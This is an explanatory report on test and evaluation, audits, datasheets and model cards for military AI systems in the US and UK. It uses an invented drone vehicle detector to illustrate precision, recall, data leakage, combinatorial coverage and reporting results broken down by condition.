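# Audits, adversarial evaluation and documentation of defence AI systems

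## How learned systems are tested and approved for military use

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data, not from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such systems to pick out objects in video and draft documents, and want to use them to help plan operations. Before a learned system enters service, people have to gather evidence about how it behaves and judge it against stated criteria to decide whether it is good enough for the job. Defence officials call most of this work test and evaluation.

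Evidence about a system comes from trials, from developers' documents on its data, design and limits, and from adversarial evaluation, in which someone deliberately tries to make the system fail. Auditors, who had no part in building the system, may check whether this evidence is sound. The United States and the United Kingdom publish the best record of the process, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from those two countries.

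### What the systems do today

The best-known military image-recognition system is Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Maven has since grown into a command platform, the Maven Smart System, built around Palantir software. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through that platform during the 2026 campaign against Iran. This use produced roughly 1,000 ranked targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

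Language-model assistants do more ordinary work. The Pentagon's portal for them, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that two more models joined it on 31 August 2026. Staff may use them with sensitive but unclassified data, for jobs such as policy papers, logistics and travel forms.

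There is much less public evidence on planning agents. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. A planning agent might take a commander's goal, look up fuel stocks and road conditions, and return several possible plans. GAO found agentic AI among the uses it examined, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* includes planning support among current uses of defence AI. The clearest example is the UK's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the Defence Secretary and four other senior defence leaders announced in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). One of the taskforce's four jobs is to build AI into military planning, though this is still an aim.

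Two name changes can confuse readers of American documents. Since 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War under an executive order, although a formal change needs an act of Congress. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which houses Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The main testing rules predate both changes and use the earlier names.

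### Why testers cannot check a learned system like ordinary code

With ordinary software, engineers split each requirement into smaller ones until every piece matches some lines of code. They can then read the code, test each piece and trace any fault back to the requirement it breaks. In a machine-learning system, no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a tank". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that governs British military AI, warns that machine learning often prevents engineers from completing the last step, matching requirements to code.

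Training a learned system adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs match the examples. A computer vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning that a tester could inspect. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes learned systems from AI that follows hand-written rules, which it treats as "just software" that standard methods can handle.

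Testers also cannot try every input. A grey-scale image only 100 pixels square, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Testers have to use a sample, which is a good guide only if the system behaves similarly on similar inputs. According to the guidebook, learned models can react sharply to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalise from any particular test.

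Retraining also complicates testing. Training usually involves chance, for example in the parameters' starting values, so the same data can yield different models on different runs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to run operational tests of AI, tells testers to plan for this. In practice, a test result applies to only one version of a model. A developer who retrains a model to cope with snow may unknowingly make it worse in woodland.

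Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, called it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The committee gave the example of a model that mislabels an object it never met in training, and pointed out that the error is much worse when the label feeds a targeting decision. Users may not notice the failure, because the model still returns a label, often with a high confidence score, and nothing on the screen shows that conditions have changed.

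### An invented example: the vehicle detector

Suppose an army wants a model that detects armoured vehicles in drone video. A small surveillance drone sends video to a ground station, where the model draws a box around anything it classes as an armoured vehicle and gives each box a confidence score. An analyst looks at the boxes and decides what to report. The model has no link to any weapon. Its developer trained it on hand-labelled daylight video filmed in summer at three training areas, but the army intends to use it all year.

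Testers cut some fresh video into 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain an armoured vehicle. The detector raises 90 alarms. Eighty are right, and ten turn out to be lorries and farm machinery. Two measures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80 ÷ 90, or about 89%.
- Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds: 80 ÷ 100, or 80%.

A detector with low precision wastes the analyst's time on false alarms, and if its recall is low, it leaves vehicles unreported. A unit can usually improve either measure by changing the confidence score at which the detector raises an alarm, but this makes the other worse.

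Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, would be a poor guide because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%. The detector here scores only slightly higher, at 99.7% (9,970 of the 10,000 tiles).

Precision also depends on where the army flies the drone. If only 10 tiles in 10,000 contain a vehicle in a quiet sector, a detector with the same recall finds 8 of them, and at the same false-alarm rate it still raises about 10 false alarms. Precision falls to 8 ÷ 18, or 44%, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer's original precision figure would not reflect this mild distribution shift.

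The published figures on Maven are totals, such as the Pentagon data Kane and Chaudhry cite for 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Nobody can calculate precision or recall from these totals because they omit how many nominated targets were wrong and how many real targets the system missed. Stanley (2026), the head of CDAO, told the House Armed Services Committee in May 2026 that the question about AI in the campaign was no longer "whether it works". The totals show heavy use and high speed, which is weaker evidence than that claim requires.

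### From requirement to service

The process starts with requirements. For the detector, the army might ask for recall of at least 90% and precision of at least 80%, in daylight, in every season. Under the British directive, the requirements for a learned system must describe its operating context, including what the training and test data should cover. If the requirements don't mention winter, the detector may well go untested in snow.

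Developmental testing comes next, to find faults and check whether the system meets its requirements. With recall of 80%, the detector fails and goes back to its developer. The test plan has to include a data card, which documents a dataset, and a model card, which documents what a model is for and how well it performs. Testers also need video the developer has never had, since a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned to handle new ones.

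In operational testing, real users try the system on realistic missions. The army would have analysts from a reconnaissance unit use the detector with a poor radio link and vehicles under camouflage nets. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must examine whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A detector that met every requirement on recorded video could still fail at this stage if analysts stopped watching the parts of the picture without boxes, because they would not catch the vehicles that the model misses.

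The US Air Force has traditionally tested aircraft in two separate phases, developmental and operational. A system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed was cleared for use. Testing ended when the service declared the system fully operational, often years later. A National Academies committee judged that this process had worked well for most weapons over 70 years but fails for AI, where developers keep retraining the model as conditions change.

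Testing a system is separate from deciding to field it. A test might show that a vehicle detector finds 80 out of 100 vehicles. Evaluators compare that result with the requirement and work out what any shortfall would mean for a patrol. Auditors, who did not build the system, examine it or the programme behind it against stated criteria. They might check whether any of the test video was also in the training data. An official decides whether to field the system and accepts the remaining risk. That official could reasonably approve a detector for summer use only, even though it missed its target, or refuse one that met every target.

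In the United States, there is now pressure to make this decision sooner. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that are not in statute, including those on testing. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for future purchases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The board could waive much of the testing detail described above, because it comes from the department's own manuals. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object to cutting evaluation short because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. If they are right, the 30-day target could slow adoption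 instead of speeding it up as intended.

The US manual has test organisations support monitoring after a system is fielded, including automatic alerts, ways to switch the system off, and a return to an earlier version if performance drops. The programme must also set out in advance which changes will trigger new tests. For the detector, the first snowfall would be a sensible trigger. Units would then have to send winter video back to the people who retrain the model, but the National Academies committee warned that many forward units will lack the bandwidth.

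### Who does what

In the United States, the programme manager runs the project and must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details. Operational test agencies plan and run the operational tests, and withhold test data from the developer. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees that work and, for systems on its oversight list, approves any departure from the manual. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance on how to test AI and helps develop common tools.

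CDAO is also responsible for Maven, so the same office that advises on testing also fields one of the Pentagon's most important AI systems. GAO notes that since August 2025 CDAO has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing. The team that can waive requirements is also in that office, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This doesn't show that Maven has been tested badly, but it makes the operational test office more important as a check, because that office is outside that reporting chain.

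The British system relies more on named senior people and on levels of approval. Project teams develop or buy the system, and a separate verification team checks a learned model on separate data. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that the right processes exist and submits a yearly statement of assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) makes clear that these officers are not testers or certifiers. The Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance. Who approves a project depends on the ethical risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks, major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

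The United States and Britain also test military AI against ethical principles. The American principles, adopted in 2020, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes being able to be switched off if the system behaves in unintended ways. The British principles, published in 2022, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

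The rules cover some kinds of system more fully than others. The Department of Defense manual concentrates on models trained on labelled examples, such as the vehicle detector. It explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the assistants on GenAI.mil or any planning agent based on a language model. The British directive is broader and covers language models in personnel systems and AI that proposes courses of action, but not low-risk office tools. However, its cover note calls it in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

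## Data sheets and the data used for testing

The vehicle detector's developer trained it on summer video, but nobody could tell this from the finished model. Testers have to learn it from the people who collected the data, usually through a data sheet, also called a data card. Testers then have to check the data itself, including the data they plan to use in their own tests.

### Where datasheets came from

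The idea comes from civilian research. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed it from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset, so a developer could easily pick one up without knowing what it was fit for. Their datasheet has seven groups of questions:

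- Motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.
- Composition: what the items are, how many there are, what errors they contain, and whether they represent some larger set.
- Collection: how, when and by whom the data was gathered.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what people have used the dataset for, and what they should not use it for.
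- Distribution: who may have it, and under what licence or export controls.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors and how users hear about new versions.

Data sheets were meant to prevent failures caused by data that didn't match the people or places a model would be applied to, or that carried unwanted biases. Three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women were as high as 33%. Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified the tech industry's gender bias. A detector trained without images of snow has a similar problem when it is used in snow.

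Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before they collect any data, and to answer them by hand, because the questions are partly meant to make them think. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies, teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones if these had their own section, so the final version spreads them through the other sections.

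A datasheet is only the dataset creators' account of the data. Gebru and colleagues say that it does not prove what a dataset contains, and that creators can't foresee every use of the data.

### What a defence data card records

The Pentagon's AI centre at the time, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), took up the idea in 2021. *Enabling AI with Data Cards*, which JAIC published that year, describes a catalogue of datasets for defence teams to browse, with cards covering each one's intended uses, labelling and validation. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing now gives a fuller list of what a card should cover. Ideally, a card names the data's source and a contact, explains when and why the data was collected, and describes the items and labels with examples. It also lists every transformation, any synthetic data, and known limits or risks.

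For the vehicle detector, the main entries might look like this:

- Provenance: colour video from one type of surveillance drone, filmed over three army training areas between June and August. The range office holds the originals.
- Labelling: two contractors drew boxes around armoured vehicles, and an army instructor settled their disagreements.
- Coverage: daylight, in clear weather and rain. There is no fog, snow or infrared video, and every vehicle belongs to the army's own fleet.
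- Security: the video's classification, where it is stored, who has had access, and whether anyone has checked it for data poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with the data.

The coverage entry is probably the most useful to a tester, who can see from it that the detector needs a winter trial. But coverage has no line of its own in the guidebook's list, so a developer could leave it out and still appear to have filled in the card. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI (RAI), is more helpful here because it has teams ask whether they undersampled any class, whether the data represents the place of use, and whether it is out of date. It also has them ask whether anyone could know the right label. An analyst looking at a blurred shape under trees may only be guessing that it is a tank, and the model would then be trained on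 that guess as if it were correct.

According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the original datasheet already includes some security-relevant information and needs only a few more questions.

Several people share the work of writing a card. The developer knows most of the facts, the programme manager has to make sure the card is written, and testers review it and run their own analysis of the data. CDAO's *Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* includes a table showing which role supplies which fields. CDAO says teams should update the card at each stage of development and deployment, and Gebru and colleagues want a new datasheet with every new version of a dataset.

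The American rules on data cards are loose. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires a test strategy to include data cards, but elsewhere it tells programme managers to develop them only "as necessary". The guidebook calls them a best practice. A programme could probably comply with a card that contains very little information.

### The four datasets

The manual, in force since December 2024, divides a programme's data into four sets. It uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, meaning checks a developer makes while building the model.

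| Dataset | What people use it for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developer and testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Developer and testers |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Developer and testers |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | Testers and the programme's trusted agent |

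Developers and testers share the third set so that both measure the model in the same way. The validation set comes from the same population as the training data, and the test set may too. A detector could therefore do well on both sets without being tested outside the three summer training areas.

The independent test set is supposed to close this gap. It shares no items with the other three, and it must represent operations, using existing scenarios such as those from defence planning. It should mix familiar conditions with new ones, allow for faulty inputs, and grow over time. The test organisations withhold it with the help of a "trusted agent", whom they and the programme manager appoint jointly. The manual doesn't specify whom this agent answers to, which matters because a programme manager usually wants the system to pass.

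The test set is withheld mainly because a developer might train on it, but a developer can also spoil it by using its scores to choose between models. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the detector, each of which would really find 80% of vehicles, and scores them all on the same 100 vehicles. Luck will raise some scores and lower others, and if the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The developer may submit that version in good faith, but it will still find only about 80% of vehicles in fresh video.

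The guidebook describes a cheaper arrangement that is hard to reconcile with the manual. Developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing, and the guidebook suggests that outside testers could use part of this as their independent set. For the vehicle detector, that would mean more summer video from the same three places, which the developer may well have seen already. Testing on this video would reveal whether the model had memorised its training images, but not how well it detects vehicles in snow.

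### Representativeness

A test set is representative if its mix of conditions matches the mix in real use. Under the guidebook, testers check how often each category appears and which categories appear together. If most tanks in the test video stand on roads, but a real enemy hides them in woods, the test can include the right number of tanks and still be too easy.

Training data needs the same check. The guidebook describes a fault called "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training data had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. A detector trained mostly on clips of armoured vehicles could similarly report vehicles that aren't there.

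A fully representative test set may have to be very large. In the quiet sector described earlier, only 10 image tiles in 10,000 contained a vehicle, so testers would need 100,000 tiles to collect 100 vehicles. In practice they would add extra vehicle pictures. This has little effect on the recall estimate, but the testers then have to recalculate precision for the proportion of vehicle tiles that the unit will actually meet.

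### Independence and leakage

Leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model or its developer before the test. The score then partly measures memory.

Video leaks easily between training and test sets. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so if a developer divides the frames between the sets at random, near-copies will end up in both. Suppose that 50 of the 100 vehicles in a test set also appear in the training clips. The detector finds all 50 of those and 40 of the 50 it has never seen. Its measured recall is 90%, enough to meet the army's requirement, but its recall on new vehicles is still 80%.

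The manual's rule that the independent set must share no "common instance" with the others doesn't clearly prevent leakage, because neighbouring frames are technically different instances. Testers are better protected if they split the data by larger units, such as whole flights or, better still, whole sites. They can also search for near-duplicates and compare scores on old and new locations. A large drop at the new locations could mean leakage or a real weakness in the model, but either way the original score was too high for the planned use.

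### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the test data includes the situations that matter, however rare. With ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests run. This measure doesn't apply to many AI components, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) thinks coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate.

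One way to measure the coverage of test data is to count combinations of conditions. Suppose an army adds an infrared camera to its drone. Testers list three terrains, four kinds of weather, two sensors and three ranges, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. Pairwise testing only requires each pair of values from different categories to appear at least once. There are 53 such pairs: 12 of terrain and weather, 6 of terrain and sensor, 9 of terrain and range, 8 of weather and sensor, 12 of weather and range, and 6 of sensor and range.

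Each test case contains six pairs, so a few cases go a long way. Twelve are enough here, and no smaller number would do, because each case can include only one of the 12 pairings of terrain and weather. This plan works:

| Weather | Open ground | Woodland | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Near, daylight camera | Middle, infrared | Far, daylight camera |
| Rain | Middle, infrared | Far, daylight camera | Near, infrared |
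| Fog | Far, daylight camera | Near, infrared | Middle, daylight camera |
| Snow | Near, infrared | Middle, daylight camera | Far, infrared |

The plan leaves out 60 of the 72 full combinations and includes only 48 of the 102 possible groups of three conditions. No case tests the infrared camera in snowy woodland, for example, so a detector that failed only there would pass all 12 cases. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a real fault of this kind in a medical device. It appeared only when four settings had particular values at once, and pairwise tests would probably have missed it.

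The army could test all 72 combinations, but this soon becomes impossible as conditions are added. Ten conditions with four values each give more than a million combinations, but only 720 pairs. Even large test campaigns can miss some pairs. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that 7,489 tests for a NASA spacecraft missed about 6% of them. Pairwise testing also covers only the conditions that testers list. The table above does not include camouflage nets, so full pairwise coverage would not test their effect.

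The same counting can compare two datasets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this, which for pairs works out as:

share missing = (pairs in the second dataset that are absent from the first) ÷ (all pairs in the second dataset)

In this example, the first dataset is the detector's training video and the second is the planned operations. The training video has all the terrains and ranges, but only two kinds of weather and one sensor, so it contains 29 of the 53 pairs. The share missing is 24 ÷ 53, or 45%. Testers can work this out before they fly anything, and the missing pairs show them where to expect trouble.

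There is some evidence that better coverage also improves models. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better-performing model. The manual gives coverage measures as examples of how to judge whether a test is adequate, but sets no pass mark.

### How many trials are enough

Coverage shows which conditions testers have tried, but one success in each is weak evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose the army most fears that the detector will label an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Testers make 300 separate passes over ambulances, and the detector never makes this error.

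A detector that completes n independent trials without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 300 trials the limit is about 1%, because a detector that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. To support a limit of 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

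One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need around 475 trials in total to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation only works if the trials are independent and reflect the conditions in which the system will be used. If testers took their 300 pictures on ten flights, the pictures from each flight share the same light and weather, and perhaps the same ambulance. In the worst case, the 300 pictures count as only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure can only rule out failure rates above about 26%. Testers also have to restart the count if the developer retrains the model halfway through.

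An average can also hide high failure rates in particular conditions. If the testers spread their 300 trials evenly over the 72 combinations, each gets about four. Four trials without a failure in snowy woodland with the infrared camera are compatible with a failure rate there of up to 53%. Supporting a 1% limit in every combination separately would take 21,600 trials, which few programmes could afford. Testers therefore have to decide which conditions are dangerous enough to justify most of the trials. The manual sets no minimum number of trials, so these choices depend on the test plan.

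### Synthetic data

The obvious answer to such numbers is synthetic data, which includes altered or blended versions of real items and the output of simulations. A developer could add snow to summer video, or render a thousand tanks in a virtual forest. The manual allows synthetic data in all the tests described above, including the independent set, as long as the test plan identifies which items are real.

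The great advantage of synthetic data is control. Testers can create dangerous or rare situations, change one condition at a time, and know the correct label for every picture. But in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation on the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) warn that synthetic data "is an AI solution but can also be an AI problem".

A learned model may rely on patterns that nobody has noticed. Painted snow could have the right colour but lack the tracks that a real tank leaves, and neither developers nor users usually know in advance which details the model will depend on. The guidebook suggests using principal component analysis, a statistical method, to compare the main ways in which the real and synthetic data vary. A big difference suggests a fault in the synthetic data, but a close match is only mildly reassuring, since the detail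 that matters to the model may be small.

Using one simulator to produce both the training and the test pictures also risks leakage, because a detector that has learned the simulator's quirks will score well. The guidebook adds that synthetic data makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour back to real events and to approve a dataset for a particular mission. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the department had not yet issued official guidance on how programmes should meet its rules for checking and approving data.

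Synthetic data is therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. If the detector misses a tank in painted snow, testers have good reason to film one in real snow. A thousand successes in painted snow should not count as a thousand trials in the 3/n calculation.

### Scarce combat data

Real combat footage is the most relevant test data, but it is usually scarce, and the developer can't train on any clips that testers withhold. It also shows only what someone happened to film, and often nobody can go back to check what was hidden under the trees.

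Cross-validation helps developers get more use from a small dataset. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and checks it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once. This uses every clip and gives a steadier estimate than a single split. However, the developer sees all the data, and the result applies only to conditions like those already in it, so cross-validation can't replace an independent test.

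Armies can also stage their own scenes. In an exercise, testers know exactly where each vehicle is and can repeat a pass as often as they like, but friendly crews in friendly vehicles may not hide the way an enemy would. Footage from an earlier war shows real enemies, though its terrain, equipment and tactics may be out of date. For the vehicle detector, a sensible compromise would be to use staged scenes for most trials and keep the few combat clips for the independent set. The developer would lose some valuable training material, but without those clips in the set, nobody could check whether success in exercises carries over to war.

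### Classified data

The developers who best understand a model may not have clearance to see the data on which it fails. Testers could give them a substitute to study with the sensitive details removed, but those details, such as the exact sensor or range, may be what caused the failures.

Alternatively, the developer can hand over the model to cleared staff, who run it on the data in a secure facility and release only the scores. This protects the secrets and the independence of the test, but the developer learns little about what went wrong, and outsiders have to trust that the hidden data was good. A data card with an unclassified summary would help if it included the number of items and the conditions they covered.

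### NIST's platform for undisclosed test data

A civilian version of this arrangement, NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, opened in July 2026, and taking part is voluntary (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that others can't access. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

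The platform is still small. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases. None of the first three tests is a military task, but a military service could in principle supply one, because NIST intends the platform to handle sensitive operational data. The platform protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, so secret data would need a separate system.

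Hiding the test data makes it much harder for a developer to train on it. But a developer can still submit version after version and keep the one with the best score, as in the example of the 20 detectors, unless NIST limits repeat entries or renews the data. A good score also doesn't carry over to a new task. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on other data, so an army would still have to test its vehicle detector on vehicles, in the places where it plans to fly.

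## Model cards and system cards

A data sheet describes the data used to train a model. A model card is a short document that accompanies the model and helps people decide whether to use it. In it, the developer records how well the model works, where it fails and what it was built for. A system card covers the whole system in which an army installs the model, including other models, safeguards, equipment and the people who use it.

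### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a companion to the datasheet, in response to faults that were discovered only after models had been released. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and such models came with little or no information about their performance.

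Their card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. The right-hand column below shows how a developer might fill in the card after retraining the vehicle detector with a little winter video.

| Section | What it records | Entry for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact | Version 2, an image-recognition network, with the developer's support address |
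| Intended use | Main uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Pointing analysts to armoured vehicles in drone video. Not for infrared video or for choosing targets |
| Factors | Conditions that could affect performance, and which ones the developer tested | Snow, terrain, range and camouflage could matter. Tests covered snow and terrain |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the alarm threshold | Recall and precision, with an alarm at a confidence score of 0.5 |
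| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developer chose it | 1,000 scenes with one armoured vehicle each, 900 temperate and 100 in snow, plus empty scenes to count false alarms |
| Training data | The same details for the training data, where possible | Summer video from three training areas and a few winter clips |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each condition and for combinations of conditions | Recall of 95% in temperate scenes and 65% in snow |
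| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and what the developer did about them | A missed vehicle could endanger a patrol, and a false alarm could endanger civilians |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice to users | Do not rely on the detector in snow. Camouflage is untested |

In the factors section, the developer lists every condition likely to affect performance, then lists the conditions it tested, and explains any difference between the two. In the detector's card, camouflage nets appear only in the first list, so a buyer can see that the developer has not tested the detector on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for factors among the groups that appear in the data, the instruments that recorded it and the environment. For the detector, these would be types of vehicle, cameras and weather.

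Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may disagree about where to set the threshold. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about missing nobody, while the people under surveillance would prefer few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers report every type of error and explain which they tried hardest to reduce.

### Why cards break results down by condition

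The developer could have reported one figure for recall instead of two:

(900 × 95% + 100 × 65%) ÷ 1,000 = (855 + 65) ÷ 1,000 = 92%

The army wants recall of at least 90% in every season. An official who saw only the 92% figure would probably approve the detector for use all year, although it misses about a third of vehicles in snow. A hundred scenes is a fairly small test, but chance can't explain the shortfall, because the 95% confidence interval for recall in snow runs from about 55% to 74%, well below the requirement.

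With both figures, the official has better options. The army could use the detector only when there is no snow, tell analysts to search the whole image themselves when there is snow, or send the detector back for more training on winter images.

The 92% also depends on the share of test scenes that had snow. Each extra ten percentage points of snow scenes lowers overall recall by three points, so recall falls below 90% once more than one scene in six has snow. In a month when 80% of scenes have snow, recall would be 71%.

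An average can even make a better model look worse. Suppose the developer retrains the detector and gets recall of 91% in temperate scenes and 85% in snow. Average recall on the same 1,000 scenes drops from 92% to 90.4%, so a developer looking only at the average might discard the new version. But in the snowy month, the new version would have found about 86% of vehicles, compared with 71% for the old one.

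Other failures may appear only when conditions are combined. Mitchell and colleagues call results for combinations "intersectional", a term from research on discrimination. They cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid unsuccessfully accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. They missed that it hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for factory work, so Black women could get neither kind of job.

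Suppose that half of the detector's 100 snow scenes show open ground and half show woodland. The detector finds 45 of 50 vehicles in the open and only 20 of 50 among trees. The overall figure of 65% for snow doesn't show that recall is only 40% in snowy woodland. Recall in open snow is 90%, but with only 50 scenes the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the army couldn't yet be sure that the detector meets the requirement there.

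Mitchell and colleagues tried model cards on two models. One detected smiles in photographs of celebrities, and its card showed that many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not smiling, a fault that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The other scored online comments for toxicity, and its first version performed poorly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian".

### What the American rules require

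The glossary of the Department of Defense's operational testing manual defines a model card almost exactly as Mitchell and colleagues did, but without their references to race, sex and age. The definition includes evaluation in "a variety of conditions", so a document that gave only the 92% would not really be a model card.

As with data cards, it is less clear when a programme has to have one. Two passages deal with this:

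| Where it appears | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the test strategy | "Include model cards to provide stakeholders with knowledge of the model's capabilities" | The strategy "must" do this |
| Rules on data management | "Developing documentation such as model and data cards, as necessary" | Part of the programme manager's duty to meet the data needs of testing |

The passages are compatible if "as necessary" lets the manager decide how many cards to write and when, but they conflict if it lets the manager write none. The first reading is more natural, because a test strategy can't include a card that nobody has written. But a manager short of time could cite the second passage to justify writing none, and the manual sets no minimum list of fields. Neither passage applies to generative AI.

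CDAO's responsible AI toolkit includes a template from a 2022 study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Another part of the toolkit, *SHIELD Development/Acquisition*, has teams ask whether they and the vendor have budgeted for creating and updating data, model and system cards. It also has them ask whether people with different jobs and levels of expertise can understand the cards, and whether the contract provides access for auditing the model. These questions are prompts for discussion, so answering "no" doesn't necessarily mean a team has broken a rule.

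MITRE later recommended a third document, the evaluation card. *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), a MITRE presentation prepared with the Pentagon's developmental testing office, describes it as a record of how and under what conditions testers will evaluate a model, and of the results. The presentation represents MITRE's views, not official policy.

Before testing the vehicle detector, testers could write on the evaluation card that they will use 100 snow scenes, set the alarm threshold at 0.5 and require 90% recall in each season. If they waited until they had seen the results, the programme could press them to merge the snow scenes with the rest and report 92% recall overall. MITRE wants work on all three kinds of card to start while a programme is still planning its requirements and purchases. Testers would then verify the data and model cards throughout development,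 and update the evaluation card whenever either changed.

### What the British rules require

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive requires much of what a model card contains, although its rules do not mention model cards. Every model for real-world use must come with information that lets people judge the risks of using, reusing or developing it further. That information should include the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. The directive's cover note lists a template model card among the early guidance available inside the ministry.

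The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. A developer who supplied the detector without any information about it would clearly break the rule. One who supplied a card but left out the snow results could point out that the list of contents is only recommended, but it would be hard to argue that the army could judge the risk without those results.

The directive also has a rule that the American passages on cards lack. Before anyone reuses a model, including after retraining, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have the information they need to understand it, so at least one person has a reason to study the card.

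The AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the UK's Defence AI Centre wrote to help teams and suppliers follow the directive, provides practical templates. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's model cards as short, living documents on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. They give teams a record that auditors can check and make models easier to reuse. The handbook also has data cards and system cards, because model cards alone do not cover enough of the risks or the setting. Its system card is meant to be a "single source of truth" on the risks of the whole system and its operating environment.

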